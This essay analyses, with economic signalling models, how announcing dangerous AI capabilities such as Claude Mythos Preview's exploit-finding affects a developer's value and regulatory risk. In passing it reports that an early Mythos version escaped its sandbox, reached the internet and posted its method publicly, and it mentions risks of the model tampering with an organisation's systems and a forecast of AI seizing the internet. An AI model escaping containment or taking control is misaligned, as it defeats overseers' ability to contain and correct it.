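# Does announcing a dangerous AI capability raise or lower a developer's value and regulatory risk?

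## What is a dangerous-capability announcement, and why might its effects conflict?

A dangerous-capability announcement is a public statement by an AI developer that its own model can do serious harm or help people do it. Developers have made such statements since at least 2019. Their commercial effect is hard to judge. A model is usually dangerous because it is capable, so anyone who believes the warning also learns that the developer has built something powerful. The announcement may therefore attract customers and investors, but it may also spur rivals, alarm regulators and provide evidence for people who later sue the developer.

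The most prominent case dates from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the general public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that only the most skilled humans could still match such a model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

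Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had one by morning. Nobody had trained the model specifically for this work. The skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing software. Security departments would therefore pay for the same ability that governments would fear.

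Anthropic said it held the model back because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and because it wanted defenders to fix important software before similar models spread. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected rivals to catch up in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to assemble complete attacks had concerned them most.

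No rule obliged Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, rates catastrophic risk as low and says in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on managing severe risks. Graham also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned a general release of this version. In Nolan's (2026) *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, offered another explanation, that Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to serve so large a model to everyone. If his guess was right, Anthropic gave up fewer sales than the word "withheld" suggests.

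Anthropic instead gave access to the members of Project Glasswing. The outside launch partners were three big cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined them. The terms limited use of the model to cybersecurity. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The three cloud providers were also to offer the model on their platforms, so the safety programme overlapped with the sales channel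 from the start. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations. In October it moved the members into a wider programme with three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had done something similar seven years earlier. On 14 February 2019, it published *Better language models and their implications*, which described GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released a much smaller version, which MIT Technology Review reported was 8% of the full size. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and it called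 the decision an experiment that it was not sure was right. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

In May OpenAI replaced the refusal with a "staged release". It published progressively larger versions, allowing time between them to see how people used them, and shared the largest ones privately with security and AI researchers. It released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitting that it could not know of every threat. A Cornell survey had also made OpenAI more willing to publish. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Other groups had already released larger models by then.

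Some researchers had thought the original decision prudent and others had dismissed it as a publicity stunt, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. The absence of harm by November did not settle that argument, since either a false alarm or a successful precaution could have produced it. Withholding models did not become common. Developers came to prefer testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it.

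GPT-2 is weak evidence of how a warning affects a developer commercially, because OpenAI eventually released the model and its code for free, leaving no sales to affect. OpenAI's claim also differed from Anthropic's. OpenAI was predicting what people might do with fluent text, while Anthropic could point to specific flaws that the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had confirmed by fixing them.

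### Five kinds of announcement

Both cases were restricted releases: the developer gave a model only to selected users because of what others could do with it. Such an announcement always makes a claim about a specific model, and most outsiders cannot test the claim because they cannot use the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, did have access to Mythos Preview, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found the model more capable than earlier ones. Outsiders can also check some claims later. When Anthropic made its announcement, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues therefore kept the documents describing the flaws secret and published their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text. They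 promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw, and anyone can then confirm that the text matches the fingerprint.

A developer can also declare that a model has crossed a risk threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. It released the model broadly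 the same day, with stronger protections. Only the most advanced cyber functions were to go first to testers OpenAI chose. A developer may therefore sell a model that it says has crossed a threshold. It may also withhold a model when no threshold requires it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Threshold declarations name a model and a standard, which makes them easier to check than most warnings, though the developer writes the standard and judges whether its own model meets it. "Cannot rule out" is a modest claim that very little evidence could refute. The later, firmer claim about Astra has some outside support. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards and tested the models on its hardest simulated network. GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. However,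 the test used one simulated network, and the claim is about "many" real critical systems.

Published risk reports are longer and mix warning with reassurance. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview examines whether the model might tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it. The company rated that risk very low, but higher than for its previous models. Readers can follow the reasoning, except where Anthropic blacked out the text. Anthropic's technical staff and some external reviewers may read the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions are appropriate, but other readers have to rely on their judgement.

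An incident disclosure describes something that has already happened. The Mythos Preview system card, for instance, reports that an early version escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment), reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. Outsiders can check a disclosure more easily when the incident affected people outside the company, because otherwise the company holds nearly all the evidence. When Chinese hackers used Anthropic's models in a spying campaign against 30 organisations, for example, the targets had their own records.

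The last type is an executive's general warning, which often names no model. In a video released with the Mythos news, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that more powerful models would come from his company and others, and that a plan was needed. That statement can't be tested, but a forecast with a date can turn out to be wrong. Within a month of Graham's estimate of six to 18 months, the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

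On 7 April Anthropic issued four of these five kinds of announcement at about the same time, all but the threshold declaration. Fortune had reported the model's existence a few weeks earlier, after draft blog posts turned up in a publicly accessible data store. Anyone who attributes a later share price, contract or government order to "the announcement" therefore has to specify which part of it they mean and when people first knew about it.

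### What each audience infers

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said of Mythos Preview, "It's that powerful — and that dangerous." Audiences differ in how much weight they give each of these two readings.

Investors want to know what the model will earn. To them, a credible warning suggests a technical lead, but also rules, lawsuits and products that may never reach the market. Customers want to know whether the model will do their work and whether they can trust the supplier. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Anthropic's approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", but customers outside the group given access mainly learn that they cannot buy the best model. Rivals learn that the capability is achievable and roughly how far behind they are.

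Regulators may conclude that they need to step in, that they can work with this developer, or both. The White House reportedly urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview. Courts usually consider the announcement only after something has gone wrong. A warning can be evidence that the developer knew of a danger, which matters if it then failed to act. A judge may also find that an exaggerated warning misled people who bought the developer's shares. Any of these audiences may also dismiss the warning as fear-based marketing.

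### Announcing a capability and having it

These reactions can be added up in one line:

ΔV = ΔP − R − ΔC

Here ΔV is the change in the developer's value that the announcement causes, ΔP is the change in expected profit from customers, R is the profit lost to rivals whom the announcement speeds up, and ΔC is the change in expected regulatory and legal costs. ΔC covers both regulatory risk, meaning the expected cost of new rules, orders, investigations and restrictions, and legal liability, meaning the expected cost of court cases over harm or misleading statements. ΔC can be negative if candour earns officials' trust or brings rules that burden competitors more.

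Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer announces its model is dangerous. Compared with keeping quiet, it gains $1 billion from impressed customers and loses $300 million to faster rivals. The announcement also adds two percentage points to the chance of a government order that would cost the developer $20 billion, which is an expected cost of $400 million. Overall, the developer gains $300 million by announcing. If the announcement added five points instead, the expected cost would be $1 billion and the developer would lose $300 million. In this example, whether the developer gains or loses depends on a three-point difference in a probability that nobody can observe directly.

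Suppose a second developer has no such model and earns $4 billion. In the favourable case, the first developer is worth $6.3 billion more after its announcement, but $6 billion of that gap comes from having the better model and only $0.3 billion from the warning. Isolating the announcement's effect requires comparing a developer that announces a capability with the same developer, with the same capability, saying nothing. Most casual arguments about whether "danger sells" instead compare the firm that warned with firms that had less to warn about.

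The effect of an announcement is hard to measure because we can rarely see what would have happened if the developer had stayed silent. Restricted releases make this harder because they combine a statement about danger with a refusal to sell the model widely. Anthropic could have offered Mythos Preview to the same partners quietly, or announced the danger and sold the model behind safeguards, as OpenAI later did with Astra. It gave up sales because of the restriction, but the attention it gained came at least partly from the announcement. Some of the danger would also have been visible without an announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had noticed on his own that AI-generated security reports had quickly gone from rubbish to something worth worrying about.

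GPT-5.5 is a rough substitute for the missing comparison. Its hacking ability was close to that of Mythos Preview, but OpenAI sold it to the public with strict guardrails and kept a more permissive version for vetted defenders. The two companies also differed in their customers and their relations with the government, so any difference in how they fared could have several causes. Dates can still rule out some of them. Nolan reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, which implied a rise of 58% in March alone. That rise came before the April announcement, so the announcement cannot have caused it.

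An announcement can also affect a developer's perceived value and its realised profit differently. Anthropic's valuation of around $380 billion that spring reflected investors' estimates of future profits, which a warning can change in an afternoon. Profit changes more slowly and may at first fall even as the valuation rises. Mythos Preview initially cost Anthropic up to $100 million in free usage, with no general sales to offset this. Optimistic investors may still prove right, since early estimates had Glasswing participants eventually paying about five times the price of Opus. If they prove wrong, a high valuation still helps a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic reportedly was, because it raises more money per share and the buyers bear the later loss.

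## What do economic models of signalling predict?

A developer usually knows far more about its own models than investors or regulators do. Economists call what the sender of a signal privately knows about itself its "type", and since the early 1970s they have studied how much outsiders can infer about it from what the sender does and says. How much they can infer depends mostly on what keeps the sender honest. A false signal may take more money or effort than it is worth, listeners may be able to check the facts, or the sender may have no reason to lie to this audience.

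Economists solve these models by looking for equilibria, in which no sender would do better by behaving differently and listeners' beliefs are correct given how senders behave. An equilibrium is separating if different types of sender behave differently, so that listeners can tell them apart, and pooling if all types behave alike, so that listeners learn nothing about a sender's type. A model can have several equilibria, which limits how much it can predict.

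### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes employers who cannot tell good workers from weak ones when they hire. In its main example, a weak worker produces 1 and a good worker produces 2. Education does not raise anyone's output, but an amount y of it costs the weak worker y and the good worker only y/2, counting effort as well as money. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education is at least y* and 1 to everyone else.

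A weak worker who meets the requirement y* ends up with 2 − y*, which is worse than settling for 1 if y* is above 1. A good worker who meets it ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only good workers meet it, so the employers' beliefs turn out to be right.

Education works as a signal here because it costs the good worker less. If it cost both kinds of worker the same, both would make the same choice, however high the cost. Similarly, a developer that withholds a model gives up sales, but withholding is a costly signal of capability only if it would cost a developer with a weaker model more.

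Spence also found pooling equilibria in which employers expect a certain amount of education from everybody, everybody acquires it, and employers learn nothing from it. Published risk reports could become equally uninformative if every developer, strong or weak, had to produce one to be taken seriously.

Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are good and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone 1.5. Once signalling starts, weak workers get 1, and good workers get less than 1.5 after the cost of education, because y* has to be above 1. No worker can avoid this alone, since a good worker who skips education looks like a weak one.

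### Talk that costs nothing

Many warnings take almost no money or effort to make. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled what a listener can learn from such statements when the sender's interests differ from the listener's. In their model, the sender divides the possible values of what it knows into ranges and reveals only which range contains the true value. The sender's statements are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

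In a standard version of the model, a developer's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to estimate it accurately, while the developer wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. If the listener trusted exact figures, the developer would always add 0.1, so the listener cannot trust them. The developer can still credibly say whether its capability is above or below 0.3. The listener then estimates 0.65 or 0.15, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Developers below 0.3 therefore prefer the lower estimate and those above it prefer the higher one, so none has a reason to lie.

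No finer division is believable in this example, and if the developer wanted to be overestimated by 0.25 or more, its claims would carry no information. Broad categories can therefore be believable even when precise scores are not. But a company raising money may want to look as capable as possible regardless of its true capability, in which case investors should ignore even its broad claims.

A public warning also reaches several audiences at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the simplest model of this. The truth is one of two states, each audience chooses between two actions, and the sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience. Let v₁ and v₂ be what the sender gains in states 1 and 2 by telling the first audience the truth rather than lying, assuming the audience believes what it is told. Let w₁ and w₂ be the same gains for the second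 audience.

In private, one audience can believe the sender only if v₁ and v₂ are both non-negative, and the other only if w₁ and w₂ are. In public, only the sums v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ have to be non-negative, so a strong reason to be honest with one audience can outweigh a weaker temptation to lie to the other. If the sender is honest with each audience in private, it is also honest in public, but the reverse need not hold.

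Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that talks to investors and to a rival thinking of entering its business. The firm would say anything to discourage the rival, so the rival ignores what it hears in private. Suppose investors can believe what the firm tells them in private. If investors matter more to the firm than the rival does, the firm is honest in public and the rival learns something too, which Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline. If the rival matters more, the firm's wish to mislead it makes public statements worthless to investors as well, which they call subversion.

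Economic models also describe mutual discipline, in which neither audience could believe the sender in private but both can in public. For example, a firm always wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. A lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other, so a statement that both hear may be true. An AI developer is in a similar position when it wants investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless.

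Later work supports parts of this. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extended the analysis to Crawford and Sobel's richer setting and again found that a sender who can inform both listeners privately can also inform them publicly. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found that people passed on more information in games with a separating equilibrium than in games without one, and that adding a second audience changed how senders communicated with the first. The subjects knew the payoffs, but nobody outside a developer knows exactly what it stands to gain from each audience.

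### Facts that a developer can hide but not fake

A developer can sometimes back up a claim with evidence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into models of cheap talk and models in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) illustrates the second kind with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples, where only the seller knows how many. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but cannot make a false claim, because buyers can count the apples later and hold the seller to the claim.

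If the seller says there are at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Because the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, a seller with any apples in the box does best to reveal the number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion and suggested that it could apply to a regulated firm presenting information to its regulator.

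This argument applies only to claims that listeners can easily check. Grossman's example of a claim too vague to verify is a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. OpenBSD's maintainers could verify the flaw that Mythos Preview found by looking at the code. The claim that the model was too dangerous to release was vaguer and harder to check.

Listeners also have to know that the sender is withholding information. Milgrom's buyer knows this, but outsiders often do not know whether a developer has run a particular test or has a stronger model in its laboratory, so silence may only mean that there is nothing to report. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A developer can select facts in this way in a long risk report,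 especially if readers only look at the summary.

Disclosure can also be costly. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that a fixed cost of disclosing lets some firms stay silent without looking worthless. Suppose developers' true values are spread evenly between 60 and 100, and proving one's value costs 5. A developer worth 70 is left with 65 after proving it. If all developers worth less than 70 stay silent, investors value a silent developer at 65, the average of that group. Only developers worth more than 70 therefore disclose. If the cost rises to 10, only those worth more than 80 disclose, and at 20 nobody does.

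Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes another of Verrecchia's results. When disclosure has a fixed cost, firms disclose more readily if their information is more precise, because withholding it does them more harm. Better tests of dangerous capabilities should therefore lead to more announcements, even if the AI models have not changed.

Alfred Wagenhofer (1990) replaced the fixed cost with a rival that decides whether to take an action that hurts the firm. As Ding (2026) summarises the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, the firm can give investors verifiable information, but a firm with good news may prefer to stay silent alongside firms with bad news, so that the rival never becomes confident enough to act. Investors cannot treat silence as proof of the worst, because they know that some silent firms are hiding good news from the rival. King and Wallin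 later tested a similar situation in the laboratory, with the opponent's behaviour fixed in advance, and their subjects disclosed only some of their information.

In Verrecchia's model, the best firms disclose their information because only they gain enough to cover the cost of disclosure. In Wagenhofer's model, some of these firms may stay silent, because the cost depends on what a hostile audience comes to believe. A regulator that restricts only the most capable developers is such an audience, since it decides whom to restrict based on how capable it believes each developer to be.

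### Political costs

Before these models appeared, Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978) that high reported profits expose a company to political costs such as taxes, antitrust cases and price controls. Large firms should face more of these costs because politicians and voters notice them more, so they should favour accounting rules that make them look less profitable.

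Watts and Zimmerman tested this by looking at which companies wrote to support or oppose a proposal by the US accounting standards body to adjust company accounts for inflation. Among companies whose reported earnings would fall under the proposal, larger ones were more likely to support it. This fits the hypothesis, but size is a crude measure of political exposure, since large firms also differ from small ones in their industries, their assets and the cost of changing their accounts.

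Later studies examined companies under government scrutiny. Jennifer Jones (1991) studied American companies during official investigations into whether their industries needed protection from imports. Managers have some discretion over when to record income and expenses, and these managers used it to report lower earnings in the year of the investigation. Steven Cahan (1992) found the same among companies under investigation for monopoly offences. Jerry Han and Shiing-wu Wang (1998) found it among oil refiners during the 1990 Gulf crisis, when rising petrol prices had made the public angry about oil profits.

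These are better tests than a comparison of large and small firms, because the political pressure arrives at a known time. But they measure something a little different from fear of regulation, since Jones's companies wanted to look poor so that the government would help them. All of the studies also concern fairly small adjustments to profits, which investors could partly see through. Playing down a major new capability would be a larger step, and the developer would lose more sales and investment by it.

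There is evidence that companies sometimes give investors priority over the state. Farrell and Gibbons discuss American firms that held inventory during the inflation of the 1970s. These firms could have reported lower profits and paid less tax by assuming in their accounts that they sold their newest, most expensive goods first. Many were reluctant to switch to that method, possibly because they wanted the stock market to think their profits were high, even though this meant paying more tax.

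Applied to AI, the political cost hypothesis predicts that the largest and most visible developers will play down dangerous capabilities, particularly when a government is already considering restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI did the opposite in 2026. They may have expected the political costs to be small compared with the benefits, or they may have had a goal other than raising their companies' value.

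Governments may also regulate companies for disclosing too little. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) give the example of hedge funds. In 2007, amid complaints that the funds were not transparent enough, a former head of the American securities regulator warned that regulation was coming. If silence can also lead to regulation, developers have less reason to hide a capability.

### A worked example

A small example combines these ideas. A developer is either highly capable or not, with even odds. Investors and customers together value it at 100 if they believe it is capable, 60 if they believe it is not, and 80 if they are unsure. If regulators are convinced that it is capable, they impose a restriction that costs it R. Otherwise they do nothing. R here is part of the regulatory costs ΔC in the earlier formula, where R instead stood for profits lost to rivals. For simplicity, each type of developer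 always makes the same choice rather than choosing at random.

Suppose first that the developer can only talk. It is worth 100 − R if it claims to be capable and people believe it, and 60 if it denies being capable and people believe that, whether or not it really is capable. Capable and incapable developers would therefore both rather claim to be capable when R is below 40, and both rather deny it when R is above 40. Audiences know this, so they ignore what the developer says. It stays at 80 and faces no restriction.

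Talk can separate the two types only if the restriction costs them different amounts. Claiming to be capable raises either developer's value to investors from 60 to 100, but also brings the restriction. The capable developer therefore tells the truth if the restriction costs it at most 40, and the weaker developer tells the truth if the restriction costs it at least 40. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms this is mutual discipline, since the gain from investors keeps the capable developer from hiding its capability from regulators, and the restriction keeps the weaker one from exaggerating to investors.

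This could happen when a rule imposes large fixed costs. Suppose regulators require secure data centres and outside audits. The capable developer already has most of these and spends 25 on the rest, while the weaker one starts from nothing and spends 50. A false claim would leave the weaker developer with 50 instead of 60, so it does not bluff. Even the same bill could cost the weaker developer more if it had to borrow at a higher rate to pay it.

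A ban on selling powerful models would have the opposite effect, because it would take away the capable developer's best product, and the weaker developer has no such product to lose. The type of regulation therefore matters as well as its severity, since licensing and audit rules can make a warning more believable and sales bans can make it less believable.

Even when talk can reveal which developers are capable, developers may not want it to. In the audit example, the capable developer gets 75 and the weaker one 60, but both would get 80 if nobody knew which was which. Farrell and Gibbons describe a manager who has two candidates for one promotion and does better by telling neither who will get it, because both then stay. A developer that does not yet know how good its next model will be has a similar reason to prefer vagueness. If the restriction reduces a capable developer's value by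 R, separation gives an average value of (100 − R + 60)/2, or 80 − R/2, which is less than 80.

Now suppose that a capable developer has evidence that a weaker one cannot produce, such as working attacks on real software. If it shows the evidence it is worth 100 − R. The value of staying silent depends on what investors expect:

| Cost of the restriction (R) | Capable developer shows evidence | Silent, when investors expect silence | Silent, when investors expect disclosure | Equilibrium |
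|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 60 | Disclosure |
| 30 | 70 | 80 | 60 | Disclosure or silence |
| 50 | 50 | 80 | 60 | Silence |

If investors expect even capable developers to keep quiet, they learn nothing from silence and value a silent developer at 80. A capable developer then shows its evidence only if 100 − R is more than 80, which means R is below 20. If investors instead expect capable developers to show their evidence, they take silence to mean that a developer is not capable and value it at 60. A capable developer then shows its evidence if 100 − R is more than 60, which means R is below 40.

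Disclosure is therefore the only equilibrium when R is below 20, and silence is the only one when R is above 40. Between 20 and 40, either can be an equilibrium. At R = 30, a capable developer that everyone expects to disclose gets 70 if it discloses and 60 if it stays silent. If nobody expected disclosure, it could stay silent and get 80. In Spence's model, good workers face the same problem when they pay for an education that everyone would be better off without.

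The example also shows that it is hard to say what an announcement is worth, because its value depends on what investors expect. At R = 30, with the same model, regulators and evidence, announcing costs the developer 10 if investors expect silence and earns it 10 if they expect disclosure.

The lower cutoff also depends on what outsiders already believe, because the evidence can only raise the developer's value from its current level to 100. If outsiders think there is a 90% chance that a developer is capable, they value it at 96, so proof adds only 4. If they think the chance is 10%, they value it at 64, so proof adds 36. The upper cutoff stays at 40 because it depends only on the gap between 100 and 60.

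### Where the assumptions fit AI developers poorly

Verrecchia (2001) warned in *Essays on Disclosure* that disclosure research had no unifying theory, only highly simplified models that each explain a small part of the problem. Several of the simplifications above are doubtful for AI developers, and changing them moves the cutoffs.

The example assumes that a developer cares only about its value, but some developers may also want to prevent harm, for instance by giving defenders time to repair their software. Suppose a capable developer puts a value of 15 on the harm its warning prevents. It then shows its evidence whenever R is below 35, and may do so at any R up to 55. Cheap talk can also be truthful, even when the restriction costs both types the same, because a developer with a harmless model prevents no harm by warning about it and so doesn't gain the extra 15. If the restriction costs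 both types 50, the capable developer gets 65 by telling the truth and 60 by denying its capability, while the weaker one gets 50 by bluffing and 60 by being honest.

Sincere concern for safety can therefore make an unproven warning believable, but only if the weaker developer would lose by bluffing. If R were 30, the weaker developer would gain by copying the warning, and audiences would go back to ignoring it. Audiences would also need to know that capable developers have this concern, which a developer can also claim without proof.

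Regulators can also learn what a model can do by testing it themselves, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview, or from employees and leaked documents. Suppose they have a 50% chance of discovering a silent developer's capability, and investors do not find out even if regulators do. Silence then costs R/2 on average, so an announcement adds only another R/2, and the cutoffs double to 40 and 80. If investors learned of the capability at the same time as regulators, the lower cutoff would rise only to about 27 and the upper one would stay at 40. In both cases silence becomes harder to sustain. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022) reach a related result for company managers, some of whom disclose private information before it can leak.

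Regulators may also act when they are unsure. If they imposed the restriction whenever they could not rule out a dangerous capability, a capable developer could not avoid it by staying silent like many other firms. Disclosing its evidence would raise its value by 20 and add no new regulatory cost. Disclosure would then be the only equilibrium for any R below 40.

Developers also make announcements repeatedly. Spence limited his model to people who use a market too rarely to build a reputation, and Farrell and Gibbons deliberately left reputation out. Suppose a developer caught bluffing loses 15 because nobody believes its later claims. A bluff then leaves it with 85 − R, which is less than 60 if R is above 25. Cheap talk can now separate the types whenever R is between 25 and 40, even if both types lose the same amount from the restriction.

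Reputation keeps developers honest only if people can catch a bluff. They often can when a developer says that its model has found particular flaws, but they rarely can when the developer predicts misuse, as the unsettled argument over GPT-2 shows. Reputation should therefore make claims about capabilities more honest than predictions of misuse.

Investors also come to expect reports of dangerous capabilities from a developer that has made them for several models. If it says nothing about the next model, they may conclude that progress has stalled. When R is between 20 and 40, repeated disclosure can therefore move a developer from the equilibrium where it stays silent to the one where it has to keep disclosing.

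### What the models predict

Signalling models predict that developers will announce dangerous capabilities most often when the expected restriction would reduce their value only slightly, or when regulators are likely to find out anyway. Announcements should become rarer if a government becomes more willing to restrict capable models but no better at detecting them. The best test would compare the same developer's announcements before and after such a change, since developers differ from one another in too many other ways. If a developer keeps announcing when the expected restriction would clearly reduce its value by more than investors and customers could add, it probably has another motive, such as safety.

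Announcements should also come in clusters. In the middle range, whether a developer speaks depends on what investors expect, and one prominent disclosure can change those expectations so that investors see other developers' silence as a sign of weakness. Clusters would be only weak evidence for this explanation, because rival developers often reach similar capabilities within months of each other and may announce them at about the same time anyway.

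Capable developers that outsiders underestimate have the most to gain, so a little-known developer should be keener to prove a dangerous capability than a famous one that everyone already believes has it. Announcements should also be more common among developers that need to raise money soon and among those that already meet most of the likely rules. The political cost hypothesis also predicts fewer announcements from the best-known developers, because they attract the most attention from government. If those developers make most of the announcements, either they benefit more than this example allows or they expect little political cost. They may also have a larger number of dangerous models to report, so a fair test has to compare how often developers that have a dangerous model announce it.

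Private statements should differ from public ones mainly when the developer cannot prove what it says. In private, it has an incentive to exaggerate its capability to investors and understate it to regulators, so neither should put much weight on what it says. If regulatory restrictions would hurt an exaggerating developer enough, investors should respond more to an unproven claim that regulators can also hear than to the same claim made in private.

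A developer with solid evidence should prefer to show that evidence privately to investors and large customers, who will value the developer at 100, without alerting regulators. It should go public when a private demonstration would probably leak, when it has too many customers to convince one by one, or when it wants people it cannot reach privately to protect themselves. A developer that gives customers impressive demonstrations while telling regulators that little has changed would fit the models well. A developer that gives both groups the same evidence must expect the restriction to cost it little, expect regulators to find out anyway, or care about what regulators do with the information.

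## How can outsiders tell a warning from a sales pitch?

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". Altman was competing for the same customers, so he too stood to gain from his claim whether or not it was true. Four months later, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Altman's accusation could still be right, because a developer gains from looking powerful and most people who hear its warning cannot try the model.

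### The charge and the replies

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, complained that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates for Mythos Preview, meaning how often it reports a flaw that isn't there. Without those rates, it is hard to tell how useful finding "thousands of serious flaws" is to a defender. Suppose a model makes 10,000 reports and an engineer needs an hour to check each one. If 9,000 reports are right, engineers spend just over an hour of checking per real flaw. If only 500 are right, they spend 20 hours per real flaw and might do better with the tools they already have. In both cases the developer could truthfully announce a large number of real flaws.

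Khlaaf's objection applies less to working attacks. An attack on Firefox either succeeds or fails, so the 181 working attacks that Mythos Preview produced cannot rely on imaginary flaws.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks a sincere warning can still help sell the product, whether or not anyone intends it to. His article, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and insisted that the fears of people building AI were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio accepts that the fears may be real, but reasons that companies with such enormous valuations have to be selling enormously powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He argues that a customer who believes the technology is that powerful will trust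 it with office email.

If Serazio is right, Anthropic's staff can be sincere and their warnings can still sell, so proof of one would not disprove the other. But he has little evidence about buyers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and those he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If danger sold well to the public, companies would presumably put it in their advertisements. Investors and heads of security may respond differently, and they matter more to Anthropic than television audiences do.

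In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei criticised people who had discussed AI risk in language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He wanted a sober, realistic discussion instead. In September, however, he warned that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet within a year, and perhaps in as little as six months (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). He gave a date, but only for what AI might be able to do, so he could still defend the forecast if no takeover happened.

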